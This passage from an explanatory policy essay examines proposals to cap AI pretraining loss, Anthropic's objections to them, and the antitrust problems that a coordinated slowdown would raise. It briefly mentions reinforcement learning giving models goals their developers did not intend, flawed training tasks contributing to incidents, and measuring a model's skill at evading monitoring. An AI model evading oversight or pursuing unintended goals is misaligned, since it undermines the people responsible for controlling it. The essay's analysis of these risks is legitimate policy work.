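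Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate, but described three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main one is that loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

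Kaplan also thought developers could easily game the measure by changing their training so that the loss looked worse while the model remained just as capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a company building an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z and so predicts ordinary text badly. They still consider perplexity harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, and would support a limit on it as one part of a larger system.

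Kaplan's third worry was that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give a model goals its developer didn't intend. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also pointed out that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods. Besides loss, Kaplan would track measures such as a finished model's overall ability, its skill at evading monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

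For a developer deciding whether to concede a dangerous capability, the proposal would help less than its precise measure suggests. Perplexity can't show whether a model would help a novice make a biological weapon. Somebody would also have to judge whether the safeguards were good enough to pass a limit, and the developer would again have a stake in the answer. Constantin notes that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. Until OpenAI does, the plan won't make a false finding more likely to be exposed or assure a cautious company that its rivals will accept the same burden.

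### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to slow down, and so delay better products, may be breaking American antitrust law, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one.

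Good intentions may not be enough of a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous designs. The Supreme Court held that it couldn't justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. A shared method for testing models would be easier to defend than a shared delay, because it doesn't limit what customers can buy.

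Antitrust law also has a good reason to restrict agreements between competitors. In 1969 the US government accused the main American carmakers of using a cooperation agreement on pollution controls to avoid competing to develop them. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers with an exemption could do something similar, for instance by agreeing on a weak safeguard so that none of them had to pay for a better one. That would make conceding cheaper for all of them but leave the public less safe.

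Most of the antitrust experts questioned for *AI & Antitrust* (US Chamber of Commerce, 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could specify which test results companies may share and which subjects, such as prices and release dates, they should avoid discussing. This would reduce the legal risk of cooperating on safety without permitting every kind of agreement between companies.

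Even without an exemption, each developer can adopt a limit on its own, though a court might still ask whether several identical limits were really an agreement. An agency or independent laboratory can collect sensitive results from every company without passing them to rivals. Companies can also generally lobby together for a law, even one that would restrict competition among them, and only a law would bind a developer that refused to join.
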